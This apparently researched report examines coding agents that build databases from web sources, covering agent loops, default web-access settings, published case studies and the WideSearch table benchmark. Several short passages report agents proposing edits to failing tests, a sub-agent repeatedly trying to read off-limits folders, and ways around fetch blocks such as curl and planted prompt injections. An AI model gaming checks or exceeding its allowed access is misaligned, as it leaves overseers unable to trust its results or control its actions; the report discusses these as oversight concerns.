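# Can coding agents build databases from the web on their own, and what does that mean for oversight?

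## What it means for a coding agent to build a database from the web

A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on text that produces text) running inside software that lets it write and execute programs, edit files and, if its user allows it, use the internet. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two of the best known. Programmers use them mostly to write software, but the same abilities suit reading many web pages and entering what they contain in a table, a job that used to go to research assistants and clerks. A table with a row for each country, firm or law and a column for each fact is a simple database if it is stored so that a computer can sort and search it.

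Building a database by hand is slow and expensive. *Deep Research on a Loop* (Afonso, Galiani and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the most costly tasks in empirical economics, because the facts are in statutes, government gazettes and ministry reports, often in several languages, and someone has to find, read and interpret each one.

In an invented example, a travel writer asks an agent for a table of every working lighthouse on the island of Marrow, with each tower's height, the year it was first lit and whether visitors may climb it.

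### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a web page itself. But that text can include requests, in a fixed format, to run a search, open a page or execute a program. Engineers call such a request a tool call. The harness is the software around the model that carries out these requests and enforces limits on them.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's engineers connect the model and the harness. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, facts about the computer it is running on and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call,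 and then control returns to the user.

The first tool call for Marrow might search for the island's lighthouses. The harness runs it and appends a list of links. The next call opens one of the links, and the one after that writes three rows to a file. The loop may repeat another hundred times before the model outputs a message that the table is ready.

The model decides when to stop. The basic loop doesn't check the table against the lighthouses actually on the island, so if the model writes that it has listed every lighthouse, the turn ends, even if it has missed some. Users can ask for checks and developers can build them into the harness, but one of them has to think to do so.

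The other weak spot is memory. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can take in and produce in one call, and hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex handles this through compaction, in which the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. A tower height that the model read early on and never saved may then be condensed or lost. An agent building a long table therefore has good reason to write each value to disk as soon as it reads it.

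Building an agent that can search the web takes little code. Olivares and De Jonghe (2025), in *The one-liner research agent*, build a working web researcher in a few lines by giving a model one tool, web search, and permission to use it without asking. O'Mahony (2025), in *Building your own CLI Coding Agent with Pydantic-AI*, starts with a basic chat program and gradually adds the ability to run tests, execute Python in a sandbox, and look up documentation. Adding internet search takes one line. The harness controls whether the model can access the web, which is why the makers' default settings matter so much.

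### Searching and fetching

Searching returns a list of links, sometimes with short excerpts, while fetching opens a page. If an agent fills a cell (the value for one entity in one column) from a search excerpt, it records a fact from a page it never opened.

According to Anthropic's documentation as of December 2026, Claude Code's search tool returns only titles and addresses, so the agent has to fetch a page to learn anything more. For most pages, the agent asks a question, a separate model call reads the page, and the agent receives only the answer rather than the full text. That answer can leave out details the question didn't cover. If the agent asks how tall the lighthouse at Skell Point is, the answer may be 34 metres, without the footnote explaining that the figure is measured from sea level.

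By default, Codex searches a stored index of the web that OpenAI maintains, and it uses live pages only if the user asks for them. This makes little difference for a table of lighthouses, but in a table of current ministers or ticket prices, some cells could already be out of date when the agent writes them.

### Two routes to a filled table

Once an agent has found its sources, it can read the pages and enter the values in the table itself, or it can write a program to fill it. The program may be a scraper, which extracts values from a page's underlying code, or a script that requests records from an official data interface, an address from which programs can download data in a fixed format.

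*Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the second way of working. From his phone, Willison told an agent to download a database of his blog, devise several ways to suggest tags for the old untagged entries, and save the results. The agent produced seven Python programs, four files of results and a detailed report, but skipped the web page he had also asked for. O'Mahony prefers programs because running code to compute a number is more reliable and repeatable than having the model produce the number directly.

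When the agent reads the sources itself, the cost grows with the database because every new row means more model calls. Afonso and colleagues used an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to update a tax-expenditure database for eight countries, which took 260 model calls and about $21 at list prices. The model processed 1.6 million new tokens (word fragments) of input and re-read 11.4 million, because the harness resends the accumulated conversation on every round. A scraper costs money to write and debug but almost nothing per row after that, so the total is about the same for a register of four entries as for one of forty thousand. Writing a scraper for only four lighthouses may not be worth the effort.

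A reading agent tends to make errors one cell at a time. It can invent a quotation, but Afonso and colleagues regard a different error as subtler: the agent quotes a real source accurately but misunderstands it, say by copying a number from a table whose footnote changes the denominator. Scraper errors usually affect many rows at once. A scraper that takes the wrong column gets every row wrong, and one that never follows the link to the next page returns only the first fifty entries without reporting an error. These errors are easy to find and repair, since one bad row can expose the fault and one correction fixes all the rows. Someone who checks only ten rows can miss scattered misreadings. But a reading agent's errors can also be systematic. Afonso and colleagues point out that one model's biases affect all the rows it fills, whereas the quirks of several human coders tend to average out.

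Running code is good evidence for the questions Willison asks, because a library that compiles and passes its tests works. He argues that a model's mistakes matter less in this kind of work because "the code itself doesn't lie". That argument applies poorly to databases, because a scraper can run without an error and still collect the wrong heights. Automatic checks help, as long as the agent doesn't change them. O'Mahony found that his agent sometimes responded to a failing test by proposing changes to the test, and he had to write an instruction against it. An agent whose table fails the check "no tower over 60 metres" might likewise try to change the check instead of correcting the data.

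Programs are also easier to repeat. A scraper run again next year will take the same steps, unless the site's layout has changed and broken it. A reading agent that starts afresh may try other searches, open other pages and interpret them differently, and the web itself will have changed. Afonso and colleagues address this by fixing as much as they can before the run (definitions, rules about sources, list of entities, model version) and logging each query with its results. The second run can still differ from the first, but someone can work out why.

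On Marrow, a sensible agent would probably combine the two methods. A program can extract the entries in the coastguard's register of lights because they all have the same format. The information on whether visitors may climb the towers is scattered across notices on local websites, which a person or a language model has to read.

### The four parts of the job

Besides filling in cells, an agent building a database has to determine which rows belong in it, decide what to do when sources disagree, and store each value with its source.

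The agent first has to work out which things should each get a row. The complete list of them is the entity set, and it is easy to get wrong without noticing. Marrow's tourist board lists four lighthouses: Cape Orrin, Skell Point, Harrow Rock and the Old Tower. The coastguard lists Cape Orrin, South Light, Harrow Rock and Gull Bank. The Old Tower went dark in 1988, and South Light is the coastguard's name for Skell Point, so the correct entity set is Cape Orrin, Skell Point, Harrow Rock and Gull Bank. An agent that merges the lists by name ends up with six rows. An agent that uses only the tourist board's list gets the correct number of rows, but wrongly includes the Old Tower and misses Gull Bank.

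Afonso and colleagues largely avoid this problem by fixing the list of units before collection starts. Their method suits questions of the form "for each of these 50 countries, does the policy exist?" better than "find all countries that have the policy". This restriction is reasonable for economists who study countries, but it leaves out finding the units, which may be the hardest part of many other jobs, including this one.

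Next the agent fills in the attributes. For this it needs a schema, which lists the columns and the kind of value each may hold, or preferably something stricter, such as the codebook Afonso and colleagues use. For every variable, their codebook gives a precise question, the permitted answers and rules for getting from the source to the answer. "Height", for example, is too vague a column heading and should be "Height of the tower from its base to the top of the lantern, in metres". They warn that an agent can't use common sense to make up for gaps in the codebook. That may underestimate current models, which usually find a sensible interpretation of a vague heading, though they may interpret the same heading differently in the next row.

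Sources can also conflict. The tourist board gives the height of Skell Point as 34 metres, and the coastguard gives it as 22. Afonso and colleagues have the researcher choose in advance whether to prefer the more authoritative source, prefer the more recent one, record both, or flag the conflict for a person. If the tourist board updated its page last month, a rule favouring recent sources would put 34 in the table, even though that is the height of the lamp above the sea.

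Last comes storage, with provenance: the record of a value's source, the passage it rests on, the date of access and any calculation. Afonso and colleagues require a verbatim excerpt, a working address with a date or a page reference, and a precise locator such as an article number or a table row. They also refuse to let the agent leave a cell silently blank. It must record what it searched for and why it came up empty, because a blank can mean that there was nothing to find or that nobody looked. Corrections go in as new entries alongside the old ones, so the history stays visible. After all four parts, the travel writer's table looks like this:

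| Lighthouse | Tower height | First lit | Visitors | Source of the height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Orrin | 31 m | 1871 | Yes | Coastguard register, entry 4, read 2 November |
| Skell Point | 22 m | 1904 | Yes | Register, entry 7, read 2 November; tourist board's 34 m counts from sea level |
| Harrow Rock | 28 m | 1859 | No | Register, entry 9, read 2 November; "92 ft", converted |
| Gull Bank | 12 m | Not found after search | No | Register, entry 11, read 2 November |

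### How much of the judgment the agent takes over

People used language models on data for some years before agents could do all of this, and results from the older arrangements are of little use for judging the newest one. Afonso and colleagues sort these arrangements into three tiers. In Tier I, the researcher supplies the documents and the model labels them, for instance by marking each newspaper article as favourable or hostile. In Tier II, the researcher designs a series of steps, including what to read and in what order, and the model carries out some of them. In Tier III, an agent gets a research question and a unit such as a country. It finds and weighs the sources itself, then codes the answer under rules set beforehand.

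The tiers are cumulative, since a Tier III agent still labels and extracts, but it also takes over from a person the judgment about where to look and what to trust. In Tier I a person has chosen the documents, so a wrong value is a misreading of a known text, whereas in Tier III no person may ever have opened the page a given value came from.

The scheme fits agents that read the sources themselves better than agents that write scrapers. An agent that writes a scraper designs the pipeline, which in Tier II is the researcher's job, and then a program that uses no judgment extracts the data. This seems to belong in Tier III as well, because a person who never reads the program has handed over just as much. Tier III as Afonso and colleagues practise it also starts from a detailed codebook that flags open design questions for a human to settle, whereas the travel writer started by typing one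 sentence.

### What current agents can reach by default

A user who changes no settings gets quite different access depending on the product and on where it runs.

Codex can search the web by default when it runs on a user's own computer. OpenAI's *Config basics* (May 2026 version) lists three search settings, "cached", "live" and "disabled". The default is "cached", which uses stored results to reduce exposure to prompt injection, where an agent reads text in a page or file and wrongly treats it as an instruction. OpenAI still advises users to treat stored results as untrusted. By June there was a fourth setting, "indexed". *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends it to developers working alone because it offers fresh search results without exposing the agent to arbitrary pages. Programs that the agent runs have no network access until the user enables or approves it, according to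 OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026). Codex can therefore search and read straight away, but the user must allow network access before it can use a scraper.

The cloud version of Codex, which runs on OpenAI's servers, is stricter. It had no internet access until June 2025, when OpenAI added it as an option that was off by default, as Willison noted in *Codex agent internet access*. Access was still off by default in May 2026. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how users can limit access to named domains or to requests that only retrieve data.

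Claude Code's web access is more open on a user's own machine. As of December 2026, its terminal sessions start in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each fetch and can block it, and the user sees no permission prompt before most fetches. A rule that bars the fetch tool from a site doesn't fully block access, because an agent with command-line access and no sandbox can still download the page with a utility such as curl. Each interactive session also has a limit of 200 searches, which users can raise, and the allowance refills at about 100 an hour. When the model reaches the limit, the harness instructs it to continue with what it has and say so in its answer. An agent building a table of 300 firms could reach that limit and might then research the last hundred rows much less thoroughly than the first hundred.

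As of July 2026, Claude Code's cloud sessions default to a network access level that Anthropic calls "Trusted", which allows connections only to software registries and other approved domains. A scraper running at that level couldn't reach the Marrow coastguard's website. Willison, who was starting two or three research jobs a day in 2025, gave his agents full network access and a separate repository with nothing sensitive in it.

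Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, likewise has separate tools for searching and fetching, both listed in Google's *Tools reference*. As of April 2026, it asked the user to confirm before fetching any address, according to Google's *Web Fetch Tool*.

### Three questions of oversight

All these settings control what an agent may access or change, but they don't check whether the facts it records are true, such as whether the tower at Skell Point is 22 metres high. Oversight means the ways people can know what an agent did, judge it, and stop or correct it. It has to cover the agent's permissions, the accuracy of its data, and one other matter.

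Provenance lets a person or a second agent check whether the data are right by comparing them with the register. This comparison, called verification, is separate from recording provenance, and a table full of citations is still unchecked if nobody has followed them up.

An agent could deliver a flawless table and still overstep its task. It could register an account in the travel writer's name, ignore a site's request that automated visitors keep out, or obey an instruction that someone had planted in a page. A reviewer could detect these actions only from a record of what the agent did.

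An agent can follow its instructions strictly and fill every cell correctly, yet still build a database that should not exist. A list of lighthouses harms nobody, but a list of lighthouse keepers with their home addresses and daily movements could, and the agent would use the same loop to build either. Afonso and colleagues expect cheap agents to move economists from asking whether they can build a dataset to asking "what dataset should we build?" They mean this as good news for research, and for tax policy it probably is. But cheap agents also make it less expensive to build databases that could harm people.

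## Databases that agents have built: the case reports

Most evidence on databases built by agents comes from the people who ran the agents. They report how many cells the agent filled, what it cost and what went wrong. A few researchers have also compared an agent's data with hand-collected data, and error rates come mainly from those comparisons.

### A tax database for eight countries

The most detailed case is the tax-expenditure database of Afonso and colleagues. A tax expenditure is revenue that a government gives up through provisions such as exemptions, deductions and credits. Two research institutes maintain a global database of tax expenditures that covers 218 jurisdictions. In 2026 Afonso and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex to produce a 2025 update for eight of them: Argentina, Barbados, Bolivia, Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Jamaica, and Trinidad and Tobago. They call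 their method Deep Research on a Loop, because the agent applies the same questions to one country after another.

The method uses one agent for the design stage and another for the implementation stage. The design agent turned the database's existing guide, a list of 18 prompts for a human coder, into a codebook. The codebook has 22 qualitative questions, such as whether the country regularly publishes a tax-expenditure report. It also has fields for six estimates of lost revenue: the total, and the parts due to value-added tax (VAT), personal income tax, corporate income tax, customs duties and tax holidays. Twelve more fields per country record the evidence. The design agent added three questions for Barbados and two for Jamaica, whose tax systems didn't fit the standard categories.

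The units were the eight countries. A unit can also be a country in a given year, so 30 countries over 20 years would make 600 units, and the agent would research each one separately.

An evidence policy ranks the sources, and the ranking can differ from one question to another. On a legal question, for instance, a constitution might outrank a statute, and a statute a regulation. The policy also includes the citation contract, which is what Afonso and colleagues call the rules for recording provenance.

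Each answer also has a status, which shows whether the agent found it directly, inferred it, or used a substitute measure. If an answer is missing, the agent explains why in a gap record, which distinguishes a failed search from a question that didn't apply or a conflict between sources. Answers and corrections go into one append-only ledger.

The researchers freeze all of this as a protocol before the implementation agent starts. The agent may not add a question or reinterpret a rule partway through, because it might then code Argentina under one reading of a question and Trinidad under another. If a rule turns out to be bad, the researchers can issue a new version and run the agent again, keeping the first run for comparison.

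### What the tax run produced

Afonso and colleagues ran the 260 model calls on a ChatGPT subscription, so they did not pay the $21 list price. The agent logged 110 searches, retrieved 129 sources and wrote 136 evidence records. Nearly all the sources came from governments or international organisations, and the number per country ranged from 13 for Brazil to 21 for Argentina.

The agent filled all 181 qualitative cells but only 16 of the 48 quantitative ones. Afonso and colleagues attribute the difference to a codebook rule that all the estimates for a country should normally come from the same year and the same official report, so that readers could compare them. Latin American reports often give separate figures for VAT and income tax but combine the smaller items. The agent might find a figure for customs duties in an older report, but putting it beside a 2025 figure for VAT could mislead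 readers. Unless it could justify an exception, the agent left the cell without a number and recorded the reason.

Afonso and colleagues attribute all 32 gaps to this rule, which is probably too simple. They also report that the agent sometimes found a source but couldn't extract a usable estimate, and sometimes found no usable quantitative source for a whole country. Relaxing the rule might not fill those cells. Another run without the rule would show whether it caused all the gaps, and would cost about $21.

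The complete qualitative columns need checking too. The agent may have filled all 181 cells because the questions were easy and the documents good, or because it chose a category in cases where it should have recorded a gap. It also wrote only 136 evidence records for the 197 cells it filled across all columns. One record can support several cells, so there may be nothing wrong, but someone should check that every filled cell has a record.

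The Argentine VAT figure required a judgment of its own. In the economy ministry's report of September 2025, the row for total revenue lost through VAT had no amount in pesos. The agent reconstructed the total by adding two other rows:

| Row | Million pesos | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Value-added tax | 10,632,064.4 | 1.23% |
| Value-added tax in economic-promotion regimes | 1,311,227.6 | 0.15% |
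| Total calculated by the agent | 11,943,292.0 | 1.38% |

The arithmetic is correct, but the total is right only if the first row excludes the promotion regimes. In the agent's saved excerpt, that row is labelled only "value-added tax". If it already includes the promotion regimes, the agent counted them twice and the correct figure is 1.23% of GDP. The agent's note describes the rows as separate components, which may well be right, but someone would have to open the full report to confirm it.

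Afonso and colleagues had planned a verification stage for this, in which a separate agent re-reads each cited source and judges whether it supports the recorded value. They queued that stage but did not run it, and they haven't yet compared the results with the published database. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can cover a long codebook and leave an audit trail, but not evidence of how many of the answers are right.

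### Company filings, mortgages and state laws

Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, an economist who blogs as paulgp, wanted to know whether American companies wrote more about tariffs in their annual reports after the tariff increases of 2025. In *From EDGAR Filings to a Structured Database using Claude Code*, he describes building a database in about half an hour to find out. He told Claude Code to use EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public archive, explained the archive's limit on requests, and asked for the risk section of each annual report from about 30 firms exposed to trade. The agent asked him what kind of database he wanted, how to detect language about tariffs, and what name to give EDGAR when requesting files. He chose a simple keyword search to detect the tariff language.

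The agent's program found 29 of the 30 firms. It missed Gap because the list had an outdated ticker symbol, which the agent corrected when Goldsmith-Pinkham asked about it. The program then extracted the risk section from 112 of 120 filings. When he asked about the other eight, the agent found that some Honeywell and Intel filings put "Item 1A" and "Risk Factors" on separate lines, which the program couldn't handle. After a fix, it extracted the section from 119. The last was a 3M filing with an unusual structure, which he says he would check by hand before publishing a paper.

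Goldsmith-Pinkham could see these failures because he knew to expect 120 filings, from 30 firms over four years. An agent that had to find all the trade-exposed firms in America on its own would have had no such total to check against. The 119 out of 120 figure counts filings where the program identified a section, whether or not it was the right one. He sensibly had the program flag suspiciously short extracts, but he doesn't report comparing a sample of the extracts with the original filings.

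His mortgage database, described in *Large Datasets and Structured Databases*, is far larger, with 291 million records of US mortgage applications from 2007 to 2024. He gave Claude Code the exact addresses of the files, warned it that the format changed in 2018, listed the variables he wanted and asked for a table documenting every column. He also downloaded the main files himself in advance. The agent mostly converted and merged them, so this case is better evidence about data engineering than about collecting data from the web.

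The agent handled several problems well. It noticed that the files used commas as separators, although the official documentation specified a different one. About 28 million rows had unusual codes for the purpose of the loan, and the agent asked what to do about them rather than silently changing them. It also repaired inconsistent county codes that had split Los Angeles County into several rows. But it downloaded some smaller files with commands that it didn't save in a script, so nobody could rerun the whole process.

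A sub-agent, a separate model session that the main agent had given part of the job, also kept trying to read folders that Goldsmith-Pinkham had put off limits. Instead of passing on his restriction, the main agent had told the sub-agent to look there. He refused each request, and the sub-agent stopped asking after he added an explicit instruction.

Goldsmith-Pinkham checked the finished data against what he already knew. The counties with the most lending were around Los Angeles, Phoenix, Chicago and Houston, as he expected, and lending collapsed after 2007 and boomed in 2020 and 2021. Such checks would catch a missing year or a scrambled column, but they would probably miss a small county that had lost half its loans. He also recognised that a dip in online lenders' market share around 2018 came from a change in lender identifiers. Someone who didn't know the data could have mistaken the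 dip for a real decline.

State laws need more interpretation than mortgage records do. *Scraping laws into a research dataset with AI agents*, a blog post by lancegui, describes a plan for recording one policy across all fifty states and Washington, D.C. The plan specifies 21 columns and allows only official sources in the final coding. An agent starts with three to five well-documented states. The researcher reviews the results and revises the columns before parallel agents take about ten states each, because a bad definition would otherwise spread to all of them. The agents must save the original pages, record their search terms and write "Unclear" instead of guessing. The researcher spot-checks the links and reviews a list of ambiguous states by hand.

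lancegui is frank about the failures. Browsers crash, legal search pages behave strangely, and some states organise their statutes in surprising ways. Parallel agents also once used up a five-hour subscription allowance in about ten minutes. But the post contains neither a finished dataset nor an accuracy figure, so it is useful as advice about organising the work and can't tell anyone how good the resulting data would be.

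### Election data collected twice

The closest comparison between an agent and a person doing the same job comes from political science. In January 2026, Andy Hall of Stanford had Claude Code extend a 2020 paper he co-wrote on the effects of mailing every voter a ballot. Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then collected the new data himself, without AI. They published the comparison as *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026).

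The original paper used county results from California, Utah and Washington up to 2018. To extend it to 2024, the agent had to find out when each California county adopted the relevant voting law and collect the newer election results. It did both and wrote a new paper in less than an hour.

The agent got the adoption date right for 29 of 30 counties. It recorded Imperial County as having adopted the law by 2024, but the county didn't vote to do so until July 2025. Straus made the same mistake at first because the state's website was unclear, and he corrected it after reading a press release. For elections that both the agent and Straus had collected, their figures for turnout and Democratic vote share correlated above 0.999.

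The agent's main failure was missing whole elections. It collected presidential results for Utah and Washington in 2020 and 2024 but left out the races for governor and senator. The counts below, where each unit is one county's result in one race, come from adding up the coverage that Straus and Hall report:

| State | Results Straus collected | Of these, the agent collected |
|---|---|---|
| California | 232 | 174 |
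| Utah | 145 | 58 |
| Washington | 234 | 117 |
| Total | 611 | 349 |

The agent found 57% of the results that Straus did. The share rises to 63% without California's 2021 recall election, which another researcher might have left out. The agent also included Utah's 2022 Senate race by counting an independent candidate as a Democrat, which Straus chose not to do.

These omissions hardly affected the paper's main estimate, the effect of the reform on the Democratic vote share. The agent estimated 0.003 and Straus estimated 0.004. All the counties in Utah and Washington had already switched to voting by mail, so their missing results would have added little information about the effect of switching. But the table could not have been used to study recent governors' races in Utah.

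The definition of switching made more difference to that estimate. The agent followed the original paper and counted a California county as having switched when it adopted the state's Voter's Choice Act. But from 2020 California sent every voter a ballot, whether or not their county had adopted the act. When Straus counted all the state's counties as having switched by 2020, his estimate rose from 0.004 to 0.009. Checking the agent's adoption dates against official documents would not have exposed this problem, because nearly all the dates were correct.

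Straus and Hall conclude that the agent did the extension remarkably well and made the kinds of mistakes a person might make. They found its records too thin for others to retrace its decisions, though they say the prompt may have been too vague about record-keeping. The study covered one run on one subject, and the models available to Claude Code have improved since January 2026.

### Politicians' careers

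Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, separate reading a source from finding it. To test reading, they gave four models the online encyclopedia articles that research assistants had already used to code the careers of 197 Chinese officials for a database. The best model, Grok-4.1-Fast, beat the assistants by 7.7 percentage points on F1, a score that combines precision (the share of recorded facts that are right) with recall (the share of relevant facts that were recorded). The two leading models did better mainly because they missed fewer jobs. Coding a biography cost about $0.13 with the best model and an estimated $6.25 with an assistant.

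The test of finding sources covered 398 politicians from the United States and other OECD countries. An agent searched the web for each one, typically opening 12 to 20 documents, and a model coded what the agent found. In the comparison condition, the same model coded only the person's Wikipedia page. Searching found many more facts, raising recall by 17.4 points. It also lowered precision by 5.1 points to about 0.90, meaning that about one in ten entries in the agent's biographies failed the check.

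It is less clear that the agent would beat a person who was also searching. Wikipedia's editors don't try to list every post a minister has held, so it is easy to beat their pages on recall. Zhu and colleagues include one direct test, in which a model matched the best of three biographies that people had written independently, but the test covered only one diplomat, from Luxembourg.

Their standard of truth also has weaknesses. They pooled the facts from the competing biographies and had models check each fact against saved sources. People and a separate search service audited the checks. A fact missing from every biography never entered the pool, so its omission doesn't lower measured recall. A model checking another model's work may also accept the same misreading.

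### Databases of scientific results

Biologists, chemists and materials scientists have long employed people to copy results from papers into databases, so these fields have more hand-built datasets to compare automated ones with. Most of the automated systems in these studies are purpose-built and read papers from known collections or journals. They don't have to decide which websites to trust, and their scores are probably higher than a general agent would get on the open web.

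A database built by an agent can have fewer errors than databases curated by people. *Self Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Starling, a system that extracts records from 22.5 million biomedical papers. Jones and colleagues compared Starling with four curated databases of drug properties, such as whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain. They confirmed errors in the curated databases for 5.5% to 19.7% of the molecules compared, depending on the database, and errors in Starling for at most 1.8%.

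The comparison favours Starling in some ways. It covers only molecules for which Starling had at least three records, and it takes the majority among them, which is more reliable than any single record. When two leading models judged single records, they rejected 0.6% to 7.8% of them, depending on the task and the judge. The human reviewers looked only at molecules where Starling and the database disagreed, so they could not find errors the two shared. They also relied on documents that Starling had supplied. Even so, an error rate of almost 20% is alarming in a database that researchers use to train other models.

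Many curated databases are also incomplete. In *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases*, Rao, Jalalypour and colleagues (2026) examined two databases of compounds that make a cell destroy a chosen protein. Experts went through 22 papers and listed every relevant measurement in the text and tables. One database contained 32% of these measurements and the other 62%, although the values they did contain were mostly right. A workflow using GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.98 for one class of compounds and at least 0.93 for the other. The lower score is the better guide, because Rao and colleagues had tuned the workflow's instructions on the same seven papers they used to calculate the higher one. Reviewers also checked records that the workflow found but the databases lacked, and judged 92 of 100 correct for the first class and 33 of 40 for the second.

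Experts don't always agree about what a paper reports either. Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, continued a hand-built database of solar cells that had stopped at 2021. They had 13 specialists annotate papers and found full agreement in only 13% of cases. Because one dissenter is enough to break unanimity, each specialist could have been right about 85% of the time and full agreement would still have been this rare, if all 13 had annotated every item and made independent mistakes. On 20 papers where the researchers had settled the disagreements, the best models reached a precision above 0.9, and their errors were similar to or smaller than the differences between the experts.

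The models' mistakes often concern the conditions of a measurement. The workflow of Rao and colleagues extracted the strength of a compound's effect very accurately but did worse on the treatment's duration and concentration. In a medical review, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, a model averaged 92.0% accuracy over 23 kinds of information. It made no mistakes about the country of a study but was right only 57.6% of the time about how long after a coronavirus infection the participants had joined. Papers often give such details far from the main result, or leave the reader to infer them. A database can therefore record a result correctly but mislead anyone who compares it with other results, because the conditions recorded with it are wrong.

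Some results are much worse. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found a mean accuracy of 72.9%, and the AI made at least one error in every study it extracted. About a quarter of its cost entries were wrong. Errors can also cluster in a single paper. The released version of one dataset by Rao and colleagues missed 29 of the records the experts had listed. Of those, 24 came from the same paper, mostly because the workflow had skipped five compounds in a crowded table.

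Other projects report figures close to 90%. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that quotations supported 289 of 320 events proposed for a dataset of AI policies. Wu (2026), in *Skill-Based Autonomous Agents for Material Creep Database Construction*, reports that an agent succeeded in more than 90% of its attempts to read data off graphs in 243 papers on how materials deform under stress. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that agents are about 90% accurate in general. The first counts supported events, the second counts graphs, and the figure for politicians counts facts about their careers. None of them gives the chance that a whole row is right, which falls as the number of columns grows.

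The reference data can also make an agent look worse than it is. *FlyAOC* (2026), a test based on an expert-curated database of fruit-fly biology, acknowledges that an agent may find a correct fact that the curators hadn't yet added, which automatic scoring will count as an error. Rao and colleagues changed about 5% of their experts' records after the workflow disagreed with them and a second look at the papers showed that the workflow was right. This improved the reference but made it partly dependent on the workflow it was used to test. The check would also have missed any mistake that the experts and the workflow both made, because there would have been no disagreement to prompt a second look.

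Jones and colleagues also tried general research agents, which are closer to what most people would use. They asked five systems, including ones running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to build the same kinds of datasets as Starling. Many returned only a plan, which the researchers gave to Claude Code to carry out. Some of the results were existing curated databases in a new format, with any errors carried over. Others were small collections with many false entries, or large ones that were invalid. None was at once large, precise and drawn from the papers themselves. Jones and colleagues built a competing system and judged the outputs partly by inspection, so the finding needs replication. But it is much less encouraging than the results from systems that specialists had prepared for one job.

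### What the published cases leave out

People seldom publish cases in which an agent produced a useless table. The published cases therefore come from an unknown number of attempts, and nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Jones and colleagues describe failed datasets because these served as a comparison for a system that worked.

The authors are also unusually capable users. Goldsmith-Pinkham knew where the filings were, how EDGAR limits requests and how many documents to expect. Afonso and colleagues began with a codebook that specialists had already used for years. Someone who types one sentence and accepts the resulting table may get a much worse result and is less likely to notice.

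In most of the cases, the agent also did not have to work out what belonged in the table. The eight countries, the 30 companies and the 50 states were on a list before it started. In the election study, the agent had to work out which races to include, and it missed about four in ten of the county results. That is only one case, but it suggests that agents may do much worse without a list.

Finally, most of the agents did their task only once. If the tax database turns out to be accurate, the reason could be GPT-5.5, the codebook, or the good public records of the countries involved, and a single run can't show which. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on many tasks with known answers, choose those tasks before anyone had seen how the agents did, and publish every score.

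## How completely agents fill tables in controlled tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, so it can provide a success rate, which the case reports can't. Most benchmarks for web agents require one hard-to-find fact per question. WideSearch (August 2025) and its Korean successor Ko-WideSearch (June 2026) require whole tables, so they come closest to testing whether agents can build a database.

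### How WideSearch marks a table

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 tasks drawn from real users' questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Each task has a question and a fixed list of columns. In one task, the agent must find the minimum grades that civil engineering master's programmes require at the Ivy League universities and Australia's Group of Eight. It has to identify the sixteen universities, then look up the requirement for each.

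Annotators searched for the answers themselves and wrote a reference table for every task. They dropped any task that a person could finish in under ten minutes or from fewer than ten web pages, and any that a model could answer completely from memory. The remaining English tables average 939 cells and the Chinese ones 2,001. One table, which lists every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, has 533 rows. In a trial on half the tasks, people needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per table.

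A program does the marking and gives zero to any answer that it can't read as a table or that has the wrong columns. It pairs the agent's rows with the reference rows using a key, the column or columns that identify each row, such as the date of a concert. A language model helps by recognising different names for the same thing. The program then compares the paired rows cell by cell. Some columns require an exact match, others allow small differences in numbers and date formats, and a language model judges columns such as venue names.

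OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, ran WideSearch itself in 2026. One answer published in OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026) shows how the scores work. The task was to list the abortion clinics operating in California in 2024 within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, with each clinic's county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. The reference table has six clinics. The agent, which had only one round of searching, returned three, all of them in the table, and got 14 of their 15 cells right. The wrong cell gave Saturday hours for a clinic that the reference lists as closed on Saturdays.

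Each F1 score below is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low.

| Score | What it counts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership F1 | Clinics that belong in the table | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 66.7% |
| Cell F1 | Cells with the right value | 14 of 15 | 14 of 30 | 62.2% |
| Row F1 | Rows with every cell right | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 44.4% |

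Table success, the strictest measure, is the share of tasks in which the table has no missing, extra or wrong rows. This answer counts as a failure.

All three clinics the agent found have addresses in Fresno. The three it missed are named after Madera, Merced and Tulare, other towns in the region. The agent probably searched for clinics in the city and ignored the 65-mile radius. The wrong Saturday hours match those in the row above, so the agent may also have copied one clinic's hours to another. Someone who checked every cell in the answer would find the wrong hours, but could easily overlook that half the clinics were missing.

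### What agents and people scored in 2025

Wong and colleagues gave six models a search tool and a page-reading tool, but no way to run code. The best single agent used OpenAI's o3 and got the whole table right in 4.5% of attempts. Letting o3 divide the work among several agents raised this to 5.1%, the highest result in the preprint. In the conference version, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a best result of 7%.

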